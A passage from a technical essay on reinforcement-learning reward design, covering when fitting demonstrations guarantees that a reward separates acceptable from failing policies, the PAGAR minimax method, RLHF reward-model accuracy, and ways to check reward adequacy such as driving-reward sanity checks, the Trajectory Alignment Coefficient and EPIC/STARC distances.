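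Small samples make this harder, because ten trips by this expert have about a 95% chance (0.995¹⁰) of including no crash. Zhou and Li say they prove that a few demonstrations can lead to a large loss, but the result in their appendix is an upper limit on the loss, which can't show that the loss is ever large.

### When a good fit is enough

Fit does guarantee separation if the learned reward is accurate wherever policies might go. Let r be a separating reward and r̂ the learned one. Let d(s, a) be the share of the data in which the agent takes action a in state s, and let ε be the average size of the error, |r̂ − r|, over the data. Finally, suppose no policy visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as the data do. The total discounted number of visits is 1/(1 − γ), so this means

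η(s, a) ≤ C d(s, a) / (1 − γ)

for the occupancy measure η of every policy. Because utility is linear in the occupancy measure,

|U_r̂(π) − U_r(π)| ≤ Σₛₐ η(s, a) |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| ≤ Cε / (1 − γ).

At worst, an acceptable policy loses Cε/(1 − γ) in utility and a failing one gains the same amount. Acceptable policies therefore remain separated from failing ones if the utility gap under r is more than twice that amount.

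With γ = 0.9 and an average error of 0.001, utilities shift by at most 0.05 if C is 5, so a gap above 0.1 is enough. If C is 1,000, the same fit to the data allows utilities to shift by 10, and the gap would have to exceed 20. No reward between 0 and 1 could meet that condition, because all utilities would lie between 0 and 10.

The driving example shows that the bound can be exact. Suppose the right crash value is −990, the learned one is −50, and the expert crashes once in 10,000 trips. The average error per trip is 940/10,000 = 0.094, which is small on a scale of 1,000. A car that crashes on every trip crashes 10,000 times as often as the expert, and the error in its utility is 10,000 × 0.094 = 940. (Each trip counts as one step, so there is no discounting.) If the expert never crashes, the average error is zero, C is infinite, and the bound puts no limit on the error in utility.

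C is a version of what researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, call a concentrability coefficient. They often need it only for the best policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a finite coefficient for the optimal policy is enough to learn a nearly optimal policy from sufficient data, while with an infinite one no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) notes that this coefficient equals 1 when the data come from the optimal policy. Expert demonstrations are therefore excellent data for finding one good policy. But separation is also a claim about every failing policy, and expert demonstrations contain few failures because experts avoid them.

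The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since potential-based shaping can change every reward greatly without changing the ranking. Also, ε measures the distance to a separating reward that nobody has, so a small shortfall or a high accuracy doesn't mean ε is small.

For preferences, only differences in reward matter. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a coefficient for this case. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) writes it as the average error when the learned reward compares a target policy with a baseline policy, divided by the root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data, for the worst reward in the class considered. One remedy is to collect comparisons of the kind of behaviour the trained policy produces. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulates the behaviour of optimised policies in a learned model of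 the environment and collects preferences on it. Its bound drops the coverage factor for the reward but keeps the one for the environment model.

### Accuracy in language models

Language models are the main practical test, because developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses and then optimise a language model against that reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't sufficient for good behaviour after training, because optimisation moves the policy to responses unlike those in the data.

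*RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' accuracy on its benchmark with the performance of language models trained against them by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy helped to identify poor reward models, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similarly good results. Performance fell significantly when the reward model had a different base model from the policy or had been trained on different prompts, and benchmark accuracy doesn't reveal these mismatches.

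Benchmark scores did stay correlated with results under best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-reward response out of N generated by a model. The coverage bound may explain why. Choosing among N samples makes a response at most N times as likely as before, so C is at most N if the data came from the same model. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on how much more likely a response can become.

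How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy performance also depends on the test pairs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same starting model against 17 reward models. Accuracy on one benchmark, M-RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' performance, while accuracy on another, CARE, explained more than 60%. Accuracy can therefore be a useful predictor, but a designer has to establish this for each benchmark and use.

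### Demonstrations as weak supervision

Zhou and Li respond to the gap between data and task by treating demonstrations as weak supervision, which narrows down the possible rewards without identifying the right one. They therefore do not search for a single best-fitting reward.

They start with a candidate set, which contains every reward whose margin is at least some number δ. Writing D = −δ for the tolerance, these are the rewards under which the expert's shortfall is at most D. The method, called PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward), then looks for the policy whose worst regret over the candidates is as small as possible:

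min over π of the maximum over r of [max_π′ U_r(π′) − U_r(π)].

The reasoning is simplest if the demonstrations represent the expert exactly and the agent could follow the expert's policy. The expert's regret is at most D under every candidate, so the minimax policy's regret is at most D too. Now suppose one of the candidates, r⁺, is a separating reward, and let L be the lowest utility of an acceptable policy under it. If D is no more than the distance from L to the highest utility, the minimax policy earns at least L under r⁺ and is therefore acceptable. Both requirements hold when

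max U_r⁺ − U_r⁺(E) ≤ D ≤ max U_r⁺ − L.

With a crash value of −990 and the expert who arrives on 99.5% of trips, D can be anything from 5 to 10. If the expert is acceptable, some D always works, because the expert then earns at least L. But D is hard to choose without knowing r⁺. If D is too small, the candidate set may contain no separating reward, and if it is too large, the guarantee no longer holds. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a strict setting and adjusting it according to how well the learned policy does. That requires a way to judge success, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

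The published theorems have stronger conditions and allow for the case where no policy exactly reproduces a finite set of demonstrations. Let W be the Wasserstein distance (a standard distance between probability distributions) from the demonstrations to the closest policy, and let K_r be the largest rate at which the return under r changes with the trajectory. The closest policy then has regret of at most K_r W + D under r.

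The theorem on weak acceptance keeps the condition described earlier, which requires H_r, the higher threshold, to be closer to the highest utility than to L_r across all the separating candidates. It adds two requirements:

- Under each separating candidate, K_r W + D is at most the distance from H_r to the highest utility.
- Under every other candidate, K_r W + D is less than the smallest distance from L_r to H_r among the separating ones.

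The conclusion doesn't need H_r. By the argument above, it is enough that K_r W + D is at most max U_r⁺ − L for every candidate r and one separating candidate r⁺. The theorem's conditions together imply this, but it also holds in a case the theorem excludes, the −990 reward under Alice's cautious ranking, where a tolerance between 5 and 10 still works.

Strong acceptance does depend on H_r. Zhou and Li keep the condition on H_r and L_r and also require, for all candidates, that K_r W + D be at most the smallest distance from H_r to the highest utility.

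Another of their theorems counts policies instead of using utilities. Its candidate rewards are all those under which at most k policies do at least as well as the expert. The learned policy is acceptable if the candidates include a separating reward and, under every candidate, fewer policies match or beat the learned policy than there are acceptable policies in total. A failing policy can't meet both conditions, because every acceptable policy beats it under a separating reward. If k is smaller than the number of acceptable policies, the expert meets the second condition, so a solution exists. Again, the designer has to know roughly how many policies she would accept.

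### An example with two targets

In their 2023 preprint, Zhou and Li illustrate the method with an agent that must visit two targets, A and B, each with probability at least 0.5 within five steps. The agent makes one choice, between two actions at the start. The first leads to B without passing A. The second leads to A, from which the agent moves on to B with probability 1/5, stays at A with probability 1/5 and otherwise misses B.

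Let x be the probability of the second action. The agent visits A with probability x and B with probability

(1 − x) + (1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125)x = 1 − (94/125)x.

It succeeds if x is between 1/2 and 125/188, or about 0.66. (The preprint prints 125/178, and the appendix to the 2024 paper has the correct figure.)

The possible rewards give ω for each step at A and 1 − ω for each step at B, with ω between 0 and 1. The reward that best fits the demonstrations, under a likelihood-based version of the margin, has ω = 1. Its optimal policy always takes the second action and reaches B less than a quarter of the time, so it fails. PAGAR makes the same choice when its tolerance is very tight, but succeeds once the tolerance is wide enough.

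A simplified calculation, which omits the time limit, the discount and the extra terms in the likelihood and treats every ω as a candidate, shows why. Under ω = 1, the second action earns 1.25 on average and the first earns nothing, so the regret is 1.25(1 − x). Under ω = 0, the first action earns 1 and the second 0.25, so the regret is 0.75x. The worst case is always one of these two extremes. The two regrets are equal at x = 0.625, which is inside the successful range.

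But none of these rewards separates successful policies from failing ones. Utility is linear in x, so it rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant, while the acceptable policies are in the middle. Some failing policy therefore always does at least as well as an acceptable one. The theorems assume a separating reward among the candidates, so they don't cover this example. The method succeeds here because its compromise between two inadequate rewards happens to fall among the acceptable policies. If the task required B with probability 0.6, x could be at most 0.53, and the same calculation would give a policy that fails.

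### The algorithm and its experiments

For larger problems, Zhou and Li train two policies, a protagonist and an antagonist, together with a neural network for the reward. Each round has four steps:

1. Both policies act in the environment and produce trajectories.
2. The antagonist trains to maximise the current reward, so that its utility approximates the highest one possible.
3. The protagonist trains on the same reward, using its own trajectories and the antagonist's.
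4. The reward changes to increase the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if its fit to the demonstrations falls below δ.

The protagonist is the policy the designer keeps. If the antagonist is a poor learner, the measured regret is too low, so the protagonist looks better than it is.

Direct estimates of the lead were too noisy, so Zhou and Li derived approximations with a proven limit on the error. The tighter limit is 2αγA/(1 − γ)², where α is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state and A is the largest advantage of any action. With their discount of 0.99, α = 0.01 and A = 1, the limit is 198. Rewards between 0 and 1 give utilities of at most 100, so this limit offers little assurance. The algorithm replaces it with an estimated penalty, and the support for doing so comes from experiments.

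The main tests used small grid mazes with random layouts, in which the agent sees only the area just in front of it. In one, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a target, and in another it has to find the opening in a wall. With ten demonstrations, PAGAR needed fewer steps of experience to learn good policies than two standard adversarial methods, GAIL and VAIL. With one demonstration, it again needed far fewer steps than VAIL. Zhou and Li also used ten demonstrations from the maze with one wall to train agents in three different mazes, where PAGAR outperformed the alternatives.

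On simulated walking and running tasks, PAGAR mostly matched the performance of the older methods in fewer iterations. A competing method, IQ-Learn, did badly on one walking task but beat PAGAR by a large margin elsewhere. Zhou and Li also added PAGAR to RECOIL, a method that learns from a fixed dataset, and averaged the scores over four runs.

| Task | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
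| HalfCheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

Three of the four averages went up, although the largest gain, on HalfCheetah, is smaller than the spread of the original scores.

All these experiments measure the returns of trained policies under each environment's built-in reward. They show that PAGAR often produces better policies from the same data, but they don't show that any learned reward separates successful policies from failing ones. The experiments could have tested this in the mazes, where success is easy to check, by collecting policies that reach the target reliably and policies that don't, then comparing their utilities under the learned reward.

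### Hedging before and after PAGAR

Others had already trained policies to do well under several plausible rewards. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) assigns probabilities to the rewards that might explain the demonstrations and balances expected return against risk. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended this to continuous environments and found that hedging across rewards beat leading imitation methods when the demonstrations were ambiguous. The Bayesian approach needs credible probabilities, but it can give little weight to far-fetched rewards, which a minimax method must treat like any other.

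Lazzati and Metelli's later framework includes PAGAR's objective as a special case. They describe which rewards the data rule out, how the designer wants to use the reward, and the loss she would suffer under each remaining candidate. They then choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. The larger that loss, the less informative the data are for the intended use, and sometimes even the best choice is too risky. In the simplified two-target example, the worst-case regret at x = 0.625 is about 0.47, on rewards where the best action earns between 0.6 and 1.25.

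The framework explains why the same data can be good for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose the expert drives perfectly and the crash value could be anything from −990 to 0. A designer who only wants to imitate the expert suffers no loss, because perfect driving is optimal for every value in that range. A designer who wants to know how much better parking is than crashing on one trip in ten can only narrow the answer to between −9 and 90. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 40.5, which could be off by 49.5. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the data don't settle which policy is better.

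Lazzati and Metelli also found that when the designer has to output a reward, the safest one, meaning the one with the best worst case, may contradict the data and so lie outside the feasible set.

### Why fit is still worth measuring

The strongest argument for data fit is that a designer can measure it. She can't check separation without knowing which policies are acceptable, and if she knew that, she might not need demonstrations. The expert's shortfall depends only on the reward, the environment and the expert's behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues give algorithms that estimate it from limited samples, for both optimal and suboptimal experts. With an extra assumption about structure, the algorithms work even in very large environments, where Lazzati and colleagues prove that estimating the whole feasible set is impractical.

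A learned reward can also be more useful than copying the expert directly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the regret bound for plain imitation grows with the square of the task's length, because one mistake takes the agent into situations the expert never demonstrated. An agent with a reward can work out how to recover, if the reward is still correct there.

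Fit is also more informative when the demonstrations come from well-chosen environments. Lazzati and colleagues list demonstrations from several environments among the ways to reduce ambiguity. Perfect driving on the dry road is consistent with any crash value c up to 10. If the expert also stays parked on the icy road, where the best driver arrives on 95% of trips, c must be −190 or lower for parking to be optimal, and the −50 reward now has a shortfall of 7. If the expert also parks on a road where the best driver arrives on 98.9% of trips, c must be about −899 or lower. In each of these parking demonstrations, the expert rejects a failing policy that a bad reward would favour, and the demonstration rules out more crash values when that policy is closer to passing.

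## Whether adequacy can be checked

A designer can measure how well a reward fits her data, but whether she can check that it is adequate depends on which definition of adequacy she uses and how much she already knows.

| Definition | What the checker must know | What refutes it | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every optimal policy is acceptable | The environment and which policies are acceptable | One optimal policy that fails | A test of every optimal policy, or a proof |
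| Strict separation | The environment and which policies are acceptable | One failing policy with at least the utility of an acceptable one | A comparison of every failing policy with every acceptable one, or a proof |
| Same ranking of all policies | The environment, and either the true reward or human judgements of pairs | One pair in the wrong order | With the true reward, a calculation; with human judgements, a judgement of every pair |
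| Success test | The test, and a way to run policies | A reward-maximising policy that fails the test | A proof that covers every reward-maximising policy |
| Temporal-logic formula | The formula, the labelling function and the environment | A reward-maximising policy that is less likely than another policy to satisfy the formula | A proof about the translation from formula to reward |

### Why refuting is easier than establishing

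Alice can refute strict separation with one acceptable policy and one failing policy that earns at least as much. In the driving example, the parked car and the driver who crashes on one trip in ten are enough to reject the crash value of −50. But however many correctly ordered pairs she finds, the next pair she checks might be in the wrong order.

The designer of a reward function usually can't check every policy. An environment with 20 states and four actions has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, or about 1.1 × 10¹². A computer that checked a million policies a second would need about 13 days. With 30 states, it would need more than 36,000 years.

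Random sampling is a weak check on adequacy. Suppose Alice knows the lowest utility of any acceptable policy, draws 299 failing policies at random and finds that all of them earn less. She can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of failing policies reach that level, but with 20 states that could still be about ten billion policies. Because training searches for high returns, it is also much more likely than random sampling to find the failing policies that break separation.

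Alice can look for counterexamples by training an agent on the reward and watching what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, and point out that the agent may behave badly because the reward is wrong or because the algorithm failed to optimise it. Comparing returns helps to tell these apart. If the trained agent fails but earns at least as much as some acceptable policy, the reward doesn't separate successful policies from failing ones. If it earns less than every acceptable policy, the training fell short and the reward may be fine.

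A proof can cover all the policies at once, but it requires a mathematical model of the task. In a small environment with known transition probabilities, the proof only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state, as Abel and colleagues' linear program does. When the task is given as a temporal-logic formula, a single proof about the translation from formula to reward can cover every environment, although for most formulas no finite amount of training guarantees a nearly optimal policy.

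The strictest definition is the easiest to check when the true reward is known and the hardest when it isn't. Skalse and colleagues report in *STARC* that, in a small environment, a computer can test in polynomial time whether two rewards rank all policies identically. Without the true reward, there are infinitely many comparisons to check, because in Bowling and colleagues' version of the definition the designer's preferences cover all lotteries over finite histories.

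### The cost of testing one policy

Most of these checks require Alice to know whether a particular policy is acceptable. If she can't calculate its crash risk, she has to run trials.

Suppose she wants to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%. If it were 1% or more, the probability of n trips without a crash would be at most 0.99ⁿ. This is below 5% when

n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so she needs 299 crash-free trips. A test that allows one crash needs 473 trips. For smaller risks, the number of crash-free trips is roughly 3 divided by the risk, so a limit of one crash in 100,000 trips requires about 300,000 of them.

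A good policy can easily fail this test. A car with a crash risk of 0.5%, half of Alice's limit, completes 299 trips without a crash only 22% of the time. If Alice tests many policies, a bad one is also likely to pass. If she tests 20 cars whose risks are all just above 1%, each has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. A designer who tests one version of a policy after another until one passes runs a similar risk.

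Estimating a success rate takes more trials than showing that a risk is small. To get within 0.02 of the true rate with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true rate is, requires

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 4,611,

or about 4,600 trials. The usual normal approximation gives about 2,400 in the worst case, a success rate of 50%. By either method, halving the margin of error quadruples the number of trials.

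Estimating utilities can take even more samples when a rare event carries a large penalty. With a crash value of −990 and drivers whose rates are whole percentages, the utility gap was 10 and the range of utilities was 1,000. To classify a policy, Alice has to estimate its utility to within 5, or 0.5% of the range. This takes about 74,000 trips per policy by Hoeffding's inequality, or about 3,000 by the normal approximation for a driver who crashes on 2% of trips.

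All of these figures assume that someone judges every trial correctly, which real verifiers often fail to do.

### Checks on published driving rewards

Some serious faults in a reward function are visible without any trials. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount, time step and ending conditions, so Knox and colleagues obtained the missing details from the researchers.

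One check compares the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would rank staying parked above crashing. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

Such a reward is easy to write by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 for every 100 metres and loses 20 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway through a ten-kilometre trip then has a return of 50 − 20 = 30, while a parked car has a return of 0.

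A second check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Write G for the return of a trajectory. The indifference point is the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and parking have equal expected returns:

G(parked) = p G(arrives) + (1 − p) G(crashes).

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crashes)) / (G(arrives) − G(crashes)).

For the toy reward with values of 10, 0 and −50, this is 50/60, the break-even point of 5/6 found earlier. Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance, so that they can compare it with accident statistics. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half the route, so

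kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route.

For a ten-kilometre route, the toy reward breaks even at 55 kilometres per crash. With a crash value of −990, it breaks even at 995 kilometres per crash. For the seven rewards that failed the first check, p is negative, so driving has the higher expected return even if every trip ends in a crash.

All nine rewards would score driving above parking even for a car that crashed more often than a drunk 16–17-year-old driver in the United States. Under the strictest reward, this would hold for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often.

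The comparison is rough. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group by 37, the estimated effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the publications used it in training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Still, the conclusion would hold even if the estimate for the teenager were wrong by a factor of 100.

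The first check shows that the seven rewards fail strict separation if a parked car is acceptable, but not necessarily if the car has to arrive. In both cases, it shows that they don't match a full ranking.

Knox and colleagues consider the objection that, if the crash penalty is too heavy, the agent may correctly learn that it drives too badly to be on the road, and so stay parked and never improve. With a crash value of −990, for example, almost every beginner does better by not moving. A driver who arrives half the time earns more by driving than by staying parked only if the crash value is above −10.

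They reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or can use reward shaping openly. For example, the crash penalty could start small and rise to its true value as the car improves. The shaping ends before training does, so it doesn't change which policies are ultimately optimal. They add that a lenient penalty wouldn't solve the problem anyway, because the size of penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving changes as the policy improves. The reply seems right, because the objection is about how to train the car, while the true reward has to specify how safe the trained car should be.

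The review also found rewards that mixed shaping with the task itself. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten publications in the close study used such terms, and none of the eight identified which part of the reward was the task and which was guidance.

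Eight groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All of them had trained an agent, watched it and adjusted the reward until the behaviour was satisfactory. The rollout method is therefore the main check, but it can fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), experts still commonly design rewards by trial and error.

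### Scoring agreement with human rankings

A designer who is choosing between two flawed rewards needs to know which is closer to her preferences, and a pass-or-fail check may reject both. In their 2025 paper, Muslimani and colleagues propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or pairs of probability distributions over trajectories such as policies produce. The coefficient measures how well the order of expected returns matches those judgements:

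σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete reversal. If the reward gives everything the same return and the person has no ties, the formula becomes 0/0, so a reward that is zero everywhere has no score.

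In the toy driving example, the person compares a safe trip, a parked car, a driver who crashes on one trip in ten, and a certain crash. That makes six pairs. With a crash value of −50, the only pair in the wrong order is the parked car and the driver who sometimes crashes, so

σ = (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) ≈ 0.67.

The coefficient doesn't require a true reward. Positive rescaling leaves it unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping if the options in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

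A much higher score is still compatible with failed separation. Take the 101 drivers with arrival probabilities in whole percentages from 0 to 100, and add the parked car. Suppose Alice ranks drivers by safety and puts the parked car just below the driver who arrives on 99% of trips. There are 5,151 pairs. With a crash value of −50, the only pairs in the wrong order are those between the parked car and the 15 drivers who arrive on 84% to 98% of trips. The coefficient is therefore

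(5,136 − 15) / 5,151 ≈ 0.994.

Yet 15 failing drivers, including one who crashes on 16% of trips, earn more than an acceptable policy.

A separating reward can also have a low score. Suppose there are two acceptable policies and eight failing ones, and a reward separates the two groups but reverses the order within each. The reward orders the 16 pairs across the groups correctly and the other 29 incorrectly, so σ = −13/45, or about −0.29.

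The coefficient also works with partial rankings, so Alice can use it to test for strict separation by including only pairs of one acceptable and one failing policy. A score of 1 then means that no pair is reversed or tied. If she includes every such pair from her sample, that score means the reward separates the acceptable policies in the sample from the failing ones. Policies outside the sample may still be out of order.

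The choice of sample matters for the ordinary coefficient too. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, and generate theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test environment, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience took part in a test of the coefficient. The environment was a small grid in which an agent must find water and food and can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw two reward functions at a time, along with an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and chose the function they thought matched the ranking better. Without the coefficient, 65% of their choices were the function that produced better policies. This rose to 93% with the coefficient and 95% when they also saw a plot of the rankings. Average reported workload, on a scale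 from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient alone.

These results depend on a good ranking, because a person who ranks trajectories badly would get a misleading score. The researchers derived the "expert" ranking from the same measure they used to evaluate the policies, so it was correct by construction. The recorded times also left out the work of producing a ranking.

In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners had the harder task of setting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. Everyone saw the returns their weights gave to 15 pairs of trajectories and which trajectory in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20%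 for the other five, and the six reported a 30% lower workload. With groups this small, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

The same paper therefore trains a reward to maximise the coefficient directly. The original coefficient changes in jumps as pairs switch order, which gives a learning algorithm no gradient to follow. The smooth version, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

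y tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. As α grows, each term approaches 1 for a pair in the right order and −1 for a pair in the wrong order, so the average approaches the coefficient when there are no ties.

Each term in Soft-TAC stays between −1 and 1, so a pair that the reward gets badly wrong has little further effect on training. Under the standard loss for preference learning, such pairs continue to affect the reward strongly. This changed the reward learned for fast driving in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. The standard loss produced a weight of 0.5 for progress along the track, while Soft-TAC produced 7.0. Agents trained on these rewards averaged 277.7 seconds per lap with the standard loss and 270.7 with Soft-TAC, compared with 276.0 with the default reward.

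The advantage was less clear in other environments. Agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed successfully in 70% of Lunar Lander attempts, compared with 50% for the standard loss, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, average returns were 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with the standard loss, while agents trained on the built-in reward reached 2,540.

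Muslimani and colleagues prove that, with error-free preferences and in the limit of large α, the best rewards under Soft-TAC are exactly those that order every pair in the data correctly. This assumes that the reward model can represent at least one such reward. The result covers only the trajectories people compared. A designer who has trained a reward on those pairs needs new pairs to check it independently.

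### An exam for the agent

Alice could also test the agent directly, with something like a driving test. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for short tests in *Value Alignment Verification* that correctly sort any agent as aligned or not. They count a policy as ε-value aligned if its regret under the human's reward is at most ε from every state. With ε = 0, the policy must be optimal from every state.

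Their exact test assumes that the human knows her own reward and that the robot maximises some reward of its own. Both rewards must be weighted sums of the same features, such as arrivals and crashes. For each state, the tester takes an action that is optimal for the human and a worse one, and works out the expected discounted feature counts that follow from each. She subtracts the worse action's counts from the optimal action's, multiplies each difference by the robot's weight for that feature, and adds the results. If the total is positive for every such pair of actions, then every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human.

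Suppose Alice's weights are 10 for an arrival and −990 for a crash, and the robot's are 10 and −50. On the dry road, perfect driving is best. Its feature counts differ from those of parking by (1, 0) and from those of the driver who crashes on one trip in ten by (0.1, −0.1). The robot's weights give 10 and 6, both positive. On the icy road, parking is best, and its counts differ from those of the best driver by (−0.95, −0.05). The robot's weights give −9.5 + 2.5 = −7, so its reward function fails there.

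On the dry road, the robot's weights pass the test even though they don't separate acceptable policies from failing ones. The test covers only optimal policies, so its guarantee doesn't hold if the robot's training stops early.

When the assumptions hold, the test can be very short. Two questions about which trajectory the robot prefers were enough in a grid where it has to reach a goal without entering water. For a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues built tests from a person's preferences instead of a known reward. The best tests were fully accurate with a simulated person's preferences, and one used only six questions. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

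Without the rationality assumption, no finite exam is conclusive if the tester can only watch the agent's actions. Brown and colleagues prove this with an agent that acts at random and happens to choose an optimal action every time. An agent that makes a mistake 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving 299 right answers in a row. If the agent is rational, a few answers reveal its reward, which determines its behaviour in states the tester never asked about. The exam can't show whether a trained neural network is close enough to rational for this inference.

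### Distance from a known reward

If a designer has a trusted reward, she can measure how far another reward is from it without training an agent. Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts both rewards to a standard form that removes potential-based shaping. It then finds the correlation ρ between them over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

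D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for a correlation of 1 and reaches 1 for a correlation of −1.

A small distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward. If an agent follows the optimal policy for the second reward, its regret under the first is at most

16 K ‖r‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖r‖ is the root-mean-square size of the first reward. K is a coverage factor: at any time step, neither optimal policy may make a transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. K is never below 1. Suppose γ = 0.9, K = 1 and every reward is 1 or −1. Utilities then lie between −10 and 10, so regret can't exceed 20. The bound is 160D, which is below 20 only if D is under 0.125, or the correlation is above about 0.97. In practice K is usually larger, which makes the requirement stricter.

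The choice of coverage distribution can hide a serious fault. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. When the coverage came from an expert, who never goes near that spot, the distance between the two rewards was 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance from the true reward to itself. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. When the coverage came from a mixture of expert and random behaviour, the distance rose to 0.397.

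*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's broad coverage includes transitions unlike those in the learned rewards' training data, where the rewards may be inaccurate.

The STARC distances also take the environment's transitions into account. A STARC distance is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC lacks this property, because two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance and still rank policies identically in every environment. In random environments with 32 states, a standard STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

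Their regret bound can also establish separation. Let r be a reward known to separate, with utility gap g, and let M be the difference between the highest and lowest utilities under r. For each STARC distance d in a given environment, there is a constant B with the following property. Whenever another reward r̂ gives π₂ at least as much utility as π₁,

U_r(π₁) − U_r(π₂) ≤ B M d(r, r̂).

If r̂ gave some failing policy π₂ at least as much utility as an acceptable policy π₁, the left side would be at least g. This can't happen when B M d(r, r̂) is less than g, so in that case r̂ separates too. With a crash value of −990 and drivers in whole percentages, g/M is 0.01, so the argument requires B times the distance to be below 0.01. If the gap is zero, no positive distance is small enough for this argument.

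In large environments, the designer has to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, though the correct distance was 0. They estimated 1.71 for the true reward's negative, so the rewards were still in the expected order, but an error of about 0.90 would make a threshold of 0.01 useless.

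All these distances require a reference reward, and a designer who has one could often train on it directly. They are most useful in benchmarks, or when the reference is impractical to evaluate at every step. Other audits also need a reference reward. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a reward from a language model's behaviour, then optionally trains a model on it and compares the training run with one that used the true reward.

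Real outcomes can replace a reference reward. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) trains an auditor to predict when a robot's reward model is overestimating the value of a candidate behaviour. A candidate counts as a mismatch if its predicted utility is at least 0.58, its utility when executed is at most 0.42, and the difference is at least 0.20. To produce these labels, someone has to execute the candidates and measure the results.

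## Whether adequacy survives a new environment or stronger optimisation

The checks described so far apply to one environment and one set of policies. But Alice's car will drive on roads she never modelled, and a better learning algorithm may find policies that nobody has tested.

### One task in several environments

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function that suits both. In their proof, an agent starts in a neutral state and moves at random to state s₁ or s₂. From then on it has two actions, a₁ and a₂. The task is to take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂.

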